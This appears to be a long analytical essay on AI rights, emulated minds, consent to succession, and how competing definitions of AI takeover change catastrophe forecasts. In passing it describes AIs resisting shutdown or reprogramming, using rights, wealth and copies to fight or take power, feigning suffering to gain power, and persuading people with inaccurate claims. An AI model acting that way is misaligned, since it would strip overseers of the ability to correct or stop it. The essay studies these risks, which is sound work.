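In *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong readers which features of democracy could survive in a world where emulated minds can be copied, and which should. They listed legitimacy, equal votes, stability and the way elections align rulers' interests with those of the people they rule. A shared vote for copies might preserve stability at the expense of equality. Another LessWrong writer complains in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* that some of Bostrom and Shulman's proposals are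 too conservative and anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts no longer fit. If minds can merge, split and restart from old backups, counting persons may be as hard as deciding how many votes each should have.

### Rights as protection against a violent takeover

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AIs some legal rights would make a catastrophic war between humans and AIs less likely, even if the AIs feel nothing. This is the best-developed argument for AI legal rights, and it doesn't depend on AIs' moral status.

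Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If 40 per cent of the AI's goals overlap with the company's, the company would rather replace it with one with 80 per cent overlap. The AI can't achieve its goals once the company has switched it off or reprogrammed it, so it has reason to resist. The company, and perhaps the government, then has a stronger reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

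As an illustration, suppose each side scores 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each side scores higher by attacking, whether its opponent keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0), so both attack and score 1.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and such a right helps one side roughly as much as it harms the other.

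They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to exterminate each other would be useless, because after a breach no victim would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer treatment. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and both would lose the gains from future bargains if they went to war.

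Suppose trade in the example adds 10 to each side's score as long as both keep the peace. Each side then scores 13 from peace and still only 5 from attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which scores 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but it doesn't create that expectation. If a very powerful AI could score 20 by taking everything, attacking would again be its better choice.

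So the argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something to sell for longer than many people expect. Even if AIs are better at every job, an AI may gain by paying humans for some tasks and saving its own time for more valuable work. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage, since cheap copying of AIs could push pay down to the cost of running a machine, as in Hanson's emulation economy.

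Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are not a panacea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that although rights of this kind could reduce AIs' incentive to seize power, as Barnett also argues, they might speed up gradual disempowerment, or make a coordinated takeover easier because the AIs would start from a stronger position. An AI with savings, lawyers and its own servers would have more to lose in a war, but it could also use those resources to fight.

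If the proposal works as its supporters hope, it makes an armed seizure of power less likely and a lawful AI majority more likely. Under Greenblatt's definition, this would lower the risk of AI takeover. Under Carlsmith's 2024 definition, both outcomes would be takeovers, although the second might not be a bad one.

Rights could also interfere with turning off a dangerous AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights, the numbers that store what a trained network has learned, and the computing resources they need to exist. These rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal partly because AIs would want legal protection from one another. That may be true, but a group of AIs could protect one another without protecting humans.

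Other proposals leave more room for control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes that courts balance an AI's rights against human rights and follow due process, so recognising those rights would not outlaw an off-switch. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that operators may be able to take an AI offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm, which is impossible with a human. An operator could therefore pause a suspect AI at once and argue about it in court later, as police can arrest someone before a trial. The main difficulty is making sure the switch still works when the AI has money, allies and copies elsewhere.

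### Splitting personhood into parts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical reasons. They think different AIs could have different bundles, whereas much of this debate treats personhood as all or nothing. They take the idea from research on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people may have some of an owner's rights without the rest, such as a right to use land but not to sell it.

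The main example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there may be no human to hold responsible. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could likewise seize the AI's money or stop its software from running. This would work even if the AI had no feelings, though it would need a stable identity, perhaps through registration.

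Alongside the ship, Leibo and colleagues discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have duties to care for it. The river's status mainly concerns what people owe it, whereas the ship's status gives it responsibilities. An AI that had taught a community's children for generations might one day have a status like the river's. Neither the ship nor the river can vote, and Leibo and colleagues describe one possible bundle of rights and responsibilities for AIs as "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that an AI could be penalised but couldn't vote.

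This approach fits the distinctions between the four claims well. A legislature could protect an AI from cruelty, let it sign contracts and make it pay for damage, while keeping elections, armies and constitutional changes under human control. It could grant powers one at a time and observe the effects. This would also make arguments about takeover more precise, because people could ask which powers AIs hold instead of whether they are persons.

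But partial personhood has an ugly history. Before the twentieth century, most countries punished women who broke the law but gave them no vote, which was also sanctionability without suffrage, and many men found this useful. Leibo and colleagues ask which rights are useful to confer, and reject the search for what persons really are. If an AI can suffer, however, its position isn't justified just because everyone else finds it convenient. They can reply that communities have repeatedly extended rights to people they once excluded. But those people had usually argued, organised and sometimes fought for their rights, and if AIs did the same, it might look very much like the start of a takeover.

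### Two ways to be wrong

People could deny moral status to AIs that have it, or grant power to AIs that feel nothing. Fernandez and colleagues compare these errors with the two correct choices and judge the first error the worst of the four outcomes. They calculate the expected harm by multiplying the chance that a type of AI is conscious by the number of such AIs and by how badly each might suffer. For ten billion AIs with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, the expected harm is the same as if ten million AIs were certain to suffer that badly.

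They are less consistent about the second error, mistakenly believing that AIs are conscious. They call it the next worst outcome in their abstract, but in their detailed assessment they give that rank to correctly believing that AIs are conscious, because conscious AIs could still suffer. They rate the danger of human disempowerment as high in both cases, largely because people who believe AIs are conscious are more likely to give them rights.

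The sensible response to uncertainty about AI consciousness depends on what is being claimed for the AI. Fernandez and colleagues cite Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness is enough to give an AI moral consideration. If the AIs turn out not to be conscious, people will have lost little by treating them well. The same small chance is a very poor reason to let AIs govern, since humans might be unable to take power back and the AIs might feel nothing. Giving each AI a thousandth of a vote wouldn't solve this, because an AI population that doubles every month would grow about a thousandfold in ten months.

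Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to reduce the harm from the first error without committing the second. If safety requires restricting AIs that might have moral status, developers could store the AIs' complete states and compensate the AIs after the danger has passed. They think it might be reasonable to spend around 0.1 per cent of an AI's running budget on such storage. The compensation would depend on later generations keeping the promise.

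There is still no accepted test for consciousness in AIs. Fernandez and colleagues reported in 2024 that experts generally doubted that the AI systems of the time were conscious, but called this agreement unstable. The theories behind such judgements are also in dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a test of two theories in *Nature*, using brain recordings from 256 people. One theory ties consciousness to the wide broadcasting of information in the brain, and the other to how tightly a system's parts are integrated. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories.

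Asking AIs whether they are conscious doesn't settle the question. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model correctly identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that models can report on their own workings, but Lindsey did not claim that it showed consciousness. Companies may also distort what models say about themselves. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, demand for lifelike companions will encourage developers to build AIs that seem to have feelings, while other commercial pressures will encourage developers to train AIs to deny having them. An AI that wanted power would also have a reason to claim that it could suffer.

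Better measurements might not be enough, because philosophers disagree about what to measure. Some think an AI with goals could have moral status without being conscious. Others think only living things can be conscious, in which case uploaded humans would feel nothing, and a world run by them would have no more conscious experience than one run by unconscious AIs.

If a definition of takeover made an exception for AIs with moral status, this uncertainty about moral status would make it unclear whether a takeover had happened. Two observers of a lawful AI majority could agree on every contract, election and court ruling, but disagree about whether it was a takeover because they held different theories of consciousness. If scientists settled which theory was right fifty years later, the answer could change even though no one had gained or lost power.

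## Could humanity consent to being succeeded?

If people freely chose to hand the world to AIs, the dispute over whether those AIs were conscious might not matter. Some definitions of takeover already rely on consent. Carlsmith's 2025 account of losing control excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, and Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to stop existing. Neither explains how billions of people could make such a choice together.

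The usual model of valid consent comes from medicine. A patient has to understand the operation, agree to it without pressure and remain free to change her mind until the surgeon begins. If she is a competent adult, nobody else can agree for her. A species has no single mind to do this. Chin and colleagues point out that a group can lose control simply because its members can't come together to choose a goal. Humanity would therefore need a rule for combining many answers into one, an arrangement for the people who said no, and a way to take account of people not yet born.

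### Knowing what the choice involves

In the chosen ending, people are well informed by assumption. In practice, one of the hardest things to know would be whether the AIs were conscious. If people stopped having children because they expected happy AIs to replace them, and the AIs felt nothing, they would have agreed to something very different from what they got.

It is unclear whether anyone could tell if a digital successor had subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely humans would be to recognise subjective experience in an AI that had it. The median answer in both groups was 60 per cent.

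A patient's consent can be valid even if her doctors turn out to be wrong, as long as they told her how uncertain they were. By that standard, the people in the chosen ending could validly consent without knowing whether the AIs were conscious, if they understood that this was uncertain. But it would be strange to take that risk for the sake of the AIs' happiness, since the AIs might not be able to feel any.

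Consent to engineered successors faces a different problem. A couple can learn a good deal about one edited gene and its risks, but nobody asks them about the population that will exist after a dozen generations of such edits, and nobody could describe it to them. The result may surprise everyone even if each decision was well informed.

### Free for each parent, forced for all

Suppose 10,000 children compete for 1,000 university places, and parents can buy a genetic change that raises exam scores but carries a small health risk. Each family values a place at 100 points and counts the risk as a loss of 5. If nobody buys the change, each child has a 10 per cent chance of a place, worth 10 points. If only one child is enhanced, that child has a 50 per cent chance, worth 45 points after subtracting the risk. If all the other children are enhanced, an ordinary child's chance falls to 2 per cent.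 If every child is enhanced, each child's chance returns to 10 per cent, which is worth only 5 points after subtracting the risk.

| | Other parents don't enhance | Other parents enhance |
|---|---|---|
| This parent doesn't enhance | 10 | 2 |
| This parent enhances | 45 | 5 |

Each parent does better by enhancing, whatever the others do, so they all enhance and end up with 5 points instead of 10. The incentives are the same as in Salib and Goldstein's model of war, except that nobody here is hostile. Every family signed the clinic's consent form, yet every parent would vote for a law that banned the procedure for everyone, including themselves. Parents' purchases are therefore poor evidence of what they want for the whole population.

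The race does harm only because most of the benefit comes from beating other children. If the enhancement also made each child healthier, and this was worth 8 points to every family that bought it, universal enhancement would be worth 13 points and the parents would vote against the ban. Competition would then push people towards something they wanted anyway. Real enhancements would probably bring both kinds of benefit, since a better memory helps a student win a place and may later help her cure a disease.

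Consent given under pressure can still be valid. A woman with appendicitis has little choice about surgery, but her consent still counts, partly because the surgeon didn't cause the illness. Similarly, each parent's signature may be enough to show that the clinic didn't wrong that parent. But the signatures together don't amount to a whole generation's consent, because the pressure on each family comes from what the other families do. An accountant might upload her mind under the same kind of pressure, if her uploaded colleagues worked a thousand times faster than she could.

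In the chosen ending, it would matter why people stopped having children. The choice could be free if they admired the AIs and were content to leave them the world. But if they stopped because they saw that their children could not earn a living in an economy run by AIs, they would be in much the same position as the parents at the clinic, even though nobody had forced them.

### Counting the votes

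In a vote of all humanity, a simple majority could overrule more than four billion people. If the rule required nine-tenths to agree, up to 830 million people could still be outvoted, and even 99.99 per cent agreement would leave 830,000 people opposed. Unanimity would protect everybody, but it would let one stubborn or malicious person block a change that everyone else wanted, which would be a serious drawback if keeping things as they were was dangerous too.

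People who lost a vote on a permanent transfer of power couldn't reverse it in a later vote, which is a good reason to require much more than a simple majority. Many constitutions already require this for amendments. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A large majority makes it easier to justify overruling the minority, but it doesn't mean the minority has consented. The vote would also have to take place before AIs could vote, or their votes might decide the result.

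Humanity could not choose to end by majority rule. A few thousand people who went on having children could probably keep the species alive, so humanity would end only if nearly everyone agreed to stop having children or if someone forced the rest to stop. The scenario excludes force, so it requires nearly unanimous agreement. With anything less, most people could leave the world to AIs, but a human minority would still be living in it.

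The Amish give some idea of what that minority would need. Around 400,000 of them live in North America, and they avoid much modern technology. They can do so partly because they own farms and have legal exemptions. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't make Amish children attend school beyond the eighth grade. People who refused to be succeeded would need land, energy and breathable air, and perhaps a government of their own. Humans might keep the Earth while their successors took the rest of space. If Greenblatt's estimate is right, the successors would give up almost nothing by this. The arrangement would last only as long as the successors respected it, since humans couldn't defend the border.

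In the engineered successors scenario, no unmodified people remain at the end. If the law had protected families who refused enhancement, some of their descendants should still be unmodified. Either every such family eventually changed its mind or died out, or refusing became too hard. That could happen without a law against refusal, as in the case of the ordinary child with a 2 per cent chance of a university place.

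### People not yet born, and the way back

People who don't exist yet can't agree to anything. If a permanent decision needed their consent, nobody could validly make one, including a decision to ban enhancement forever. If humanity chose to end by having no more children, the people who might have been born would never exist to complain, but the last children could. They would grow up in an emptying world because of a choice older people made, and they would have nobody younger to keep them company in old age.

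Engineered children also have to live with the results. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that designing a child's genes differs from bringing the child up, because a teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it but can't change her genes that way. Critics reply that nobody consents to the genes they get by chance either. Both sides could perhaps accept that each generation should leave the next at least as able to choose as it was. Preventing a disease would meet that standard, but editing children to be content with whatever their parents had decided would not, even if the children were grateful.

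The ability to change course also matters because people may discover that they were wrong. Chin and colleagues count the ability to keep resetting one's goals as part of being in control. If humanity chose to end by having no more children, people could reverse that choice for decades, until the youngest women reached their mid-forties. After that the decision would be final, unless the AIs could raise children from frozen embryos. If people instead engineered their successors, they could store unmodified DNA in case later generations wanted it back. But those generations would already have changed, and they might see no more reason to restore old genes than people now see to bring back old diseases.

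Creating conscious AIs would be harder to undo. Fernandez and colleagues warn that humans could return to a world without such AIs only through some form of violence. A transfer of power to AIs could, in principle, expire every twenty years unless humans voted to renew it, but humans would then still hold the final power, as they would with AIs they could dismiss at will.

### Succession that nobody votes on

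People might never face a single decision about succession. Most owners of a digital mind would presumably want a willing servant that didn't mind being owned or switched off. But some people might want a digital friend who was free to leave, because a servant's affection would seem fake. A faithful copy of a dead husband would have to object to being owned if he would have objected. People who uploaded themselves, or who wanted digital children, would want those minds to be free. Others might think it wrong to create a being that enjoys servitude. Developers could also accidentally create minds that wanted independence, if AIs trained for long projects came to value their autonomy or if willing servants' preferences drifted.

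Digital minds would probably ask for rights. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The survey defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 70 per cent chance that, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, at least 10,000 of them would be consistently demanding civil rights, such as self-ownership or the vote.

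Voters might grant those rights out of sympathy. A judge might decide that an existing law covered digital minds, or a government might let AIs own property because it was convenient for business. Taking the rights back would be difficult. Digital minds that could keep their earnings, vote and copy themselves might eventually hold most of the wealth and win most elections. Their values could be entirely human, and they might look after humans as people look after their grandparents. Or they might conclude that resources were wasted on humans, if they were super-beneficiaries of the kind Shulman and Bostrom describe.

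This is highly speculative. The danger of giving such minds power is fairly easy to see, so legislators might refuse from the start. But if such minds did gain power, every step could be voluntary without anyone having agreed to the outcome. For example, a widow could choose to buy a digital copy of her husband without making any choice about who should govern in 2100.

### When AIs help to make up people's minds

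Any public debate about giving power to AIs would take place partly in conversation with AIs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AIs change people's minds, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

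The AIs changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done paid research on them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. It still beat them by 4.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

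The AIs seem to have won largely by supplying so much information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human typing speed and message length, the AIs made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when a partner made things up.

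In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. They could no longer detect any effect on opinions from the human persuaders. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers, and people might hold views about the future of humanity more firmly than views about British policy. Still, if a referendum were held the day after millions of such conversations, their effect would be near its peak. Holding two votes a year apart would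 be safer, but people might keep talking to AIs about the question in the meantime, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Persuasion is part of every democratic decision, so it can't invalidate a vote by itself. But an AI arguing for government by AIs would have an interest in the result. In English law, if a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, a court will presume that he used undue influence unless he can show that she decided freely, usually by showing that she took independent advice. AIs that advised people to put AIs in charge would be in the solicitor's position, and so would the companies that sell them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these companies could decide which positions their models will argue for.

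Independent advice might be hard to find if most advisers were AIs. Voters could listen to AIs arguing on both sides, though they would need some assurance that the AI on the opposing side was really trying. The AI that wanted power might be right that it would govern better. That would be a reason to want its government, but it wouldn't show that people had freely chosen it.

### What people say now

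Dreksler and colleagues asked people whether an AI should have various rights and duties, supposing they were confident that it had subjective experience. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each of the questions below. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

| The AI should… | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
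|---|---|---|---|---|
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| be free to act without others controlling it | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |
| have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| be accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |

On these figures, far more people would punish a conscious AI for breaking the law than would let it vote. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey didn't expect opinion to move very far. Their median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would support giving such minds basic protection from harm and 30 per cent would support giving them civil rights. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

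The answers depend heavily on who asks and how. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared two groups of Americans who took the same survey in late 2024. A ban on developing sentient AI was supported by 66 per cent of a sample of 1,099 people that closely matched the national population, and by 57 per cent of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their members of the public through Prolific, earlier the same year, but only 31 per cent of them agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, or 43 per cent if neutral and unsure responses are excluded. If a change of wording can affect support for a ban this much, the wording of a referendum on succession could decide the result.

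Such surveys are reasonable evidence that Americans have not agreed to let AIs govern, since only about a third would give even a conscious AI some political rights. But surveys couldn't show that they had agreed, even if 90 per cent of respondents said they would welcome AI successors. Respondents would be giving quick answers to a hypothetical question that many had never thought about, knowing that their answers would have no effect. They also couldn't answer for people in other countries.

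### Laws against AI personhood

Legislators, unlike survey respondents, can make decisions that bind people. In the United States, some have already voted against legal personhood for AIs. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to recognise AIs, land, plants, the weather or astronomical objects as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring all AI systems nonsentient and preventing them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

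In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", mainly so that somebody would be liable for the damage they caused. But in 2020 it said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

These laws are better evidence of a collective decision than any survey, but they settle less than they appear to. A later legislature could repeal them by an ordinary vote, perhaps after its members had spent years taking advice from AIs. Ohio's legislators can declare an AI nonsentient, but their declaration doesn't determine whether it is sentient. The laws also leave the legal status of emulations unclear, so an uploaded citizen of Idaho might have to convince a court that she wasn't an artificial intelligence before she could sue.

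## How the definition changes which futures count as catastrophes

Whether a forecaster classifies uploaded people as artificial intelligences can change the estimated risk to everyone, because it determines which futures count toward the total. An Idaho court deciding the same question about an uploaded citizen would be settling only one woman's case.

The table applies seven tests to the seven test futures. "Yes" means the future counts as the loss of humanity's future (biology test), as a takeover or bad takeover (Carlsmith's 2024 reply, Greenblatt and Christiano), as a use of force that Barnett would object to, or as disenfranchisement in Bales's sense. "Open" means the test's wording doesn't settle the matter.

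| Future | Biology test | Carlsmith: takeover | Carlsmith: bad takeover | Greenblatt: takeover | Christiano: takeover | Barnett: force | Bales: disenfranchised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed seizure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful AI majority | Yes | Yes | Open | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emulation majority | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Open |
| Engineered successors | Open | No | No | No | No | No | Open |
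| Kind AI government | Yes | Yes | Open | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chosen ending | Yes | Yes | Open | No | No | No | Yes |
| Emulation coup | Yes | No | No | No | Open | Yes | Open |

Only armed seizure gets a "yes" in every column. Anyone who thinks mainly of that case could easily treat the definitions as interchangeable.

The strangest row is the emulation coup, a violent tyranny that has a "no" in three columns because the tyrants' minds come from human beings. Christiano's column depends on whether an emulated general is an AI system and, if so, whether a general who wants to rule everyone "shares our values". Under Bales's definition, one human dictator is enough to keep humanity as a group from being disenfranchised, so humanity keeps its influence if the emulations are human and loses all of it if they aren't.

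The chosen ending is a takeover under Carlsmith's 2024 wording, even though everyone agreed to it, because that wording makes no exception for consent. Whether it is a bad takeover depends on how valuable the future is, and many people would say it has very little value if the AIs feel nothing. It is also unclear whether kind AI government is a bad takeover. People live well there, but they may occupy one planet while the AIs use thousands of galaxies, and the description doesn't say what the AIs do with those galaxies.

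In Barnett's column, the "no" for the lawful AI majority assumes that nobody used force along the way, for instance to evict tenants. A "no" also doesn't always mean that he would call the transfer peaceful, because his 2025 definition of peaceful disempowerment requires humans and AIs to go on sharing power. They don't do so under a kind AI government or after a chosen ending.

### One forecast, seven totals

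Suppose a forecaster treats seven futures as mutually exclusive and gives them these probabilities: armed seizure 10 per cent, lawful AI majority 20, emulation majority 10, engineered successors 5, kind AI government 15, chosen ending 5 and emulation coup 5. That leaves 30 per cent for none of these. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Test | Total from "yes" cells | Total if "open" cells also count |
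|---|---|---|
| Biology test | 65% | 70% |
| Carlsmith: takeover | 50% | 50% |
| Carlsmith: bad takeover | 10% | 50% |
| Greenblatt: takeover | 10% | 10% |
| Christiano: takeover | 30% | 35% |
| Barnett: force | 15% | 15% |
| Bales: disenfranchised | 50% | 70% |

If engineered successors count as a new species and emulations don't count as AIs, the forecaster should report 70 per cent on the biology test, 50 on Carlsmith's definition of takeover, 30 on Christiano's and 10 on Greenblatt's. If a newspaper printed the first and last of these as the views of two experts, they would appear to disagree by a factor of seven, even though both numbers came from one person with the same beliefs.

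The opposite mistake, taking a disagreement for agreement, is harder to notice. A second forecaster might give armed seizure a 30 per cent probability and the other six futures none. If she uses Greenblatt's definition and the first forecaster uses Christiano's, both will report 30 per cent, although she thinks a violent takeover is three times as likely as he does.

With these numbers, the total depends more on whether a peaceful transfer to AIs counts as a catastrophe than on whether emulations do. Lawful AI majority and kind AI government, the two peaceful transfers, together make up 35 points. If Carlsmith dropped his exception for minds that descend from human ones, his total would rise by 15 points, from 50 to 65 per cent. If a forecaster expected emulation to arrive before other powerful AI, emulations would affect the total more than peaceful transfers would.

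### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

Christiano published several estimates in 2023 because people who asked him about the chance of "a really bad outcome from AI" were asking different questions. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent, made up of 15 per cent for takeover by AIs that humans build and 7 per cent for takeover by smarter AIs that those AIs go on to build. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly harm its future in the same period.

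The three headline figures overlap, but his breakdown makes it possible to separate them.

| | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Future irreversibly harmed without a takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The 9 per cent covers deaths from causes such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid change. The 15 per cent covers other irreversible mistakes, including a permanent dystopia. An emulation coup would probably belong there if it lasted. The chance of takeover, mass death or both is 31 per cent. Adding the 22 per cent for takeover to the 20 per cent for mass death would give 42 per cent, because it counts the 11 per cent in the top left corner twice.

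Christiano warned that his estimates had only about half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next. The estimates assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he thought the chance of one might be about 50 per cent instead of 22.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning concerns a shorter period than his 22 per cent estimate, and "loss of control" may not cover the same futures as his definition of takeover, so it does not update that estimate.

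In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct, and the expected death toll is about 50 per cent of people now alive. The death toll is an average over possible outcomes, so it would be the same if half the population were certain to die or if there were a 50 per cent chance that everybody died and otherwise nobody did.

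He builds the extinction estimate from three causes. Rapid industrial growth contributes about 15 percentage points, since AIs that didn't care about people might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. AIs that want to kill people, or do something equivalent to them, contribute about 4. The takeover itself contributes about 5, because killing people might make it easier to win or to stay in power. In the 75 per cent of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51 per cent, which he rounds to 50.

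Whether humans would survive depends largely on how much the AIs care about them. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. But he sees about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example if many AIs were racing one another to expand. One commenter objected that a slight preference can have no effect on what someone chooses, since a shopper who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches buys only peaches. Greenblatt replied that he meant the AIs would be willing to give up a little to keep humans alive, not that they would have a weak preference that any larger gain would outweigh.

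Greenblatt's 50 per cent death rate should not be applied to Christiano's 22 per cent chance of takeover, because Christiano's figure can include AIs that gain power lawfully. Greenblatt leaves those cases out, and they would presumably kill fewer people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 11 per cent, which is exactly Christiano's own figure for most humans dying because of a takeover, but the match is partly luck. In the invented forecast, Greenblatt's death rate applies only to the 10 per cent chance of armed seizure, so the expected toll from takeover is 5 per cent of humanity. Applying the same rate to the forecast's total under Christiano's definition would give 15 per cent, and under Carlsmith's 25 per cent, without any reason to expect more deaths.

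### A catastrophe with a minimum death toll

Organisations that collect forecasts need questions with checkable answers, so they tend to define catastrophes in terms of deaths and money. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting competitions, to spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or a human population below one million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

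World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic condition requires a fall of 99 per cent. A lawful AI majority wouldn't count as a catastrophe, because people survive in it and it would probably make the world richer. A kind AI government in a prosperous world wouldn't count either. A chosen ending would count as extinction if AI were considered its cause, even though nobody was harmed against their will. In the invented forecast, the probability of AI-caused catastrophe on this definition would be at most 15 per cent, which is the combined probability of armed seizure and the chosen ending. It would be 7.5 per cent if only a quarter of armed seizures led to extinction and the rest left more than a million people and a large economy. The chosen ending would then account for two-thirds of the total.

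The participants' answers to other questions show how much the choice of outcome and deadline matters.

| Question | Worried group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100? | 20% | 0.12% |
| Will more than 60 per cent of humans die within five years, before 2100? | 32% | 1% |
| Will AI cause any of several severe harms within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |
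| When will AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups differ by a factor of about 170 on the first question and 32 on the second, but by only a third on the long-term question, where severe harms include extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The longer period clearly explains some of the convergence, since the sceptics mostly expected the same dangers to arrive later. Even this broader question would not count a future in which AIs held all the power and people were healthy and content.

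The fourth question, the closest to one about takeover, was when AI would dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. At least half of the worried group expected this by 2045, but their median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was only 20 per cent. They may have expected displaced humans to live reasonably well, or the economy and population to stay above the definition's limits. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would have considered displacement bad.

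Greenblatt objected to both questions in comments under *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the institute's summary of the project. He asked whether "displaced" covered humans who took advice from loyal AIs, slowly turned themselves into AIs or carefully chose AI successors. He estimated that the institute's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeover catastrophes he expected. In a typical takeover, he expected AIs to make the economy grow enormously rather than collapse, and to keep some humans around.

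His examples included AIs that win legal rights through negotiation, compete peacefully, respect most property and gradually earn most of the world's power and resources. He called this an existential catastrophe due to AI takeover, though he accepted that people might disagree about how bad it was. In the 2025 notes he excluded power gained by honest trade from his definition of takeover. Each definition suits its purpose, since the earlier discussion was about humanity's lost potential and the 2025 notes were about deaths. But if he had made the invented forecast, he could have reported 30 per cent under the earlier definition and 10 per cent under the later one without changing his mind.

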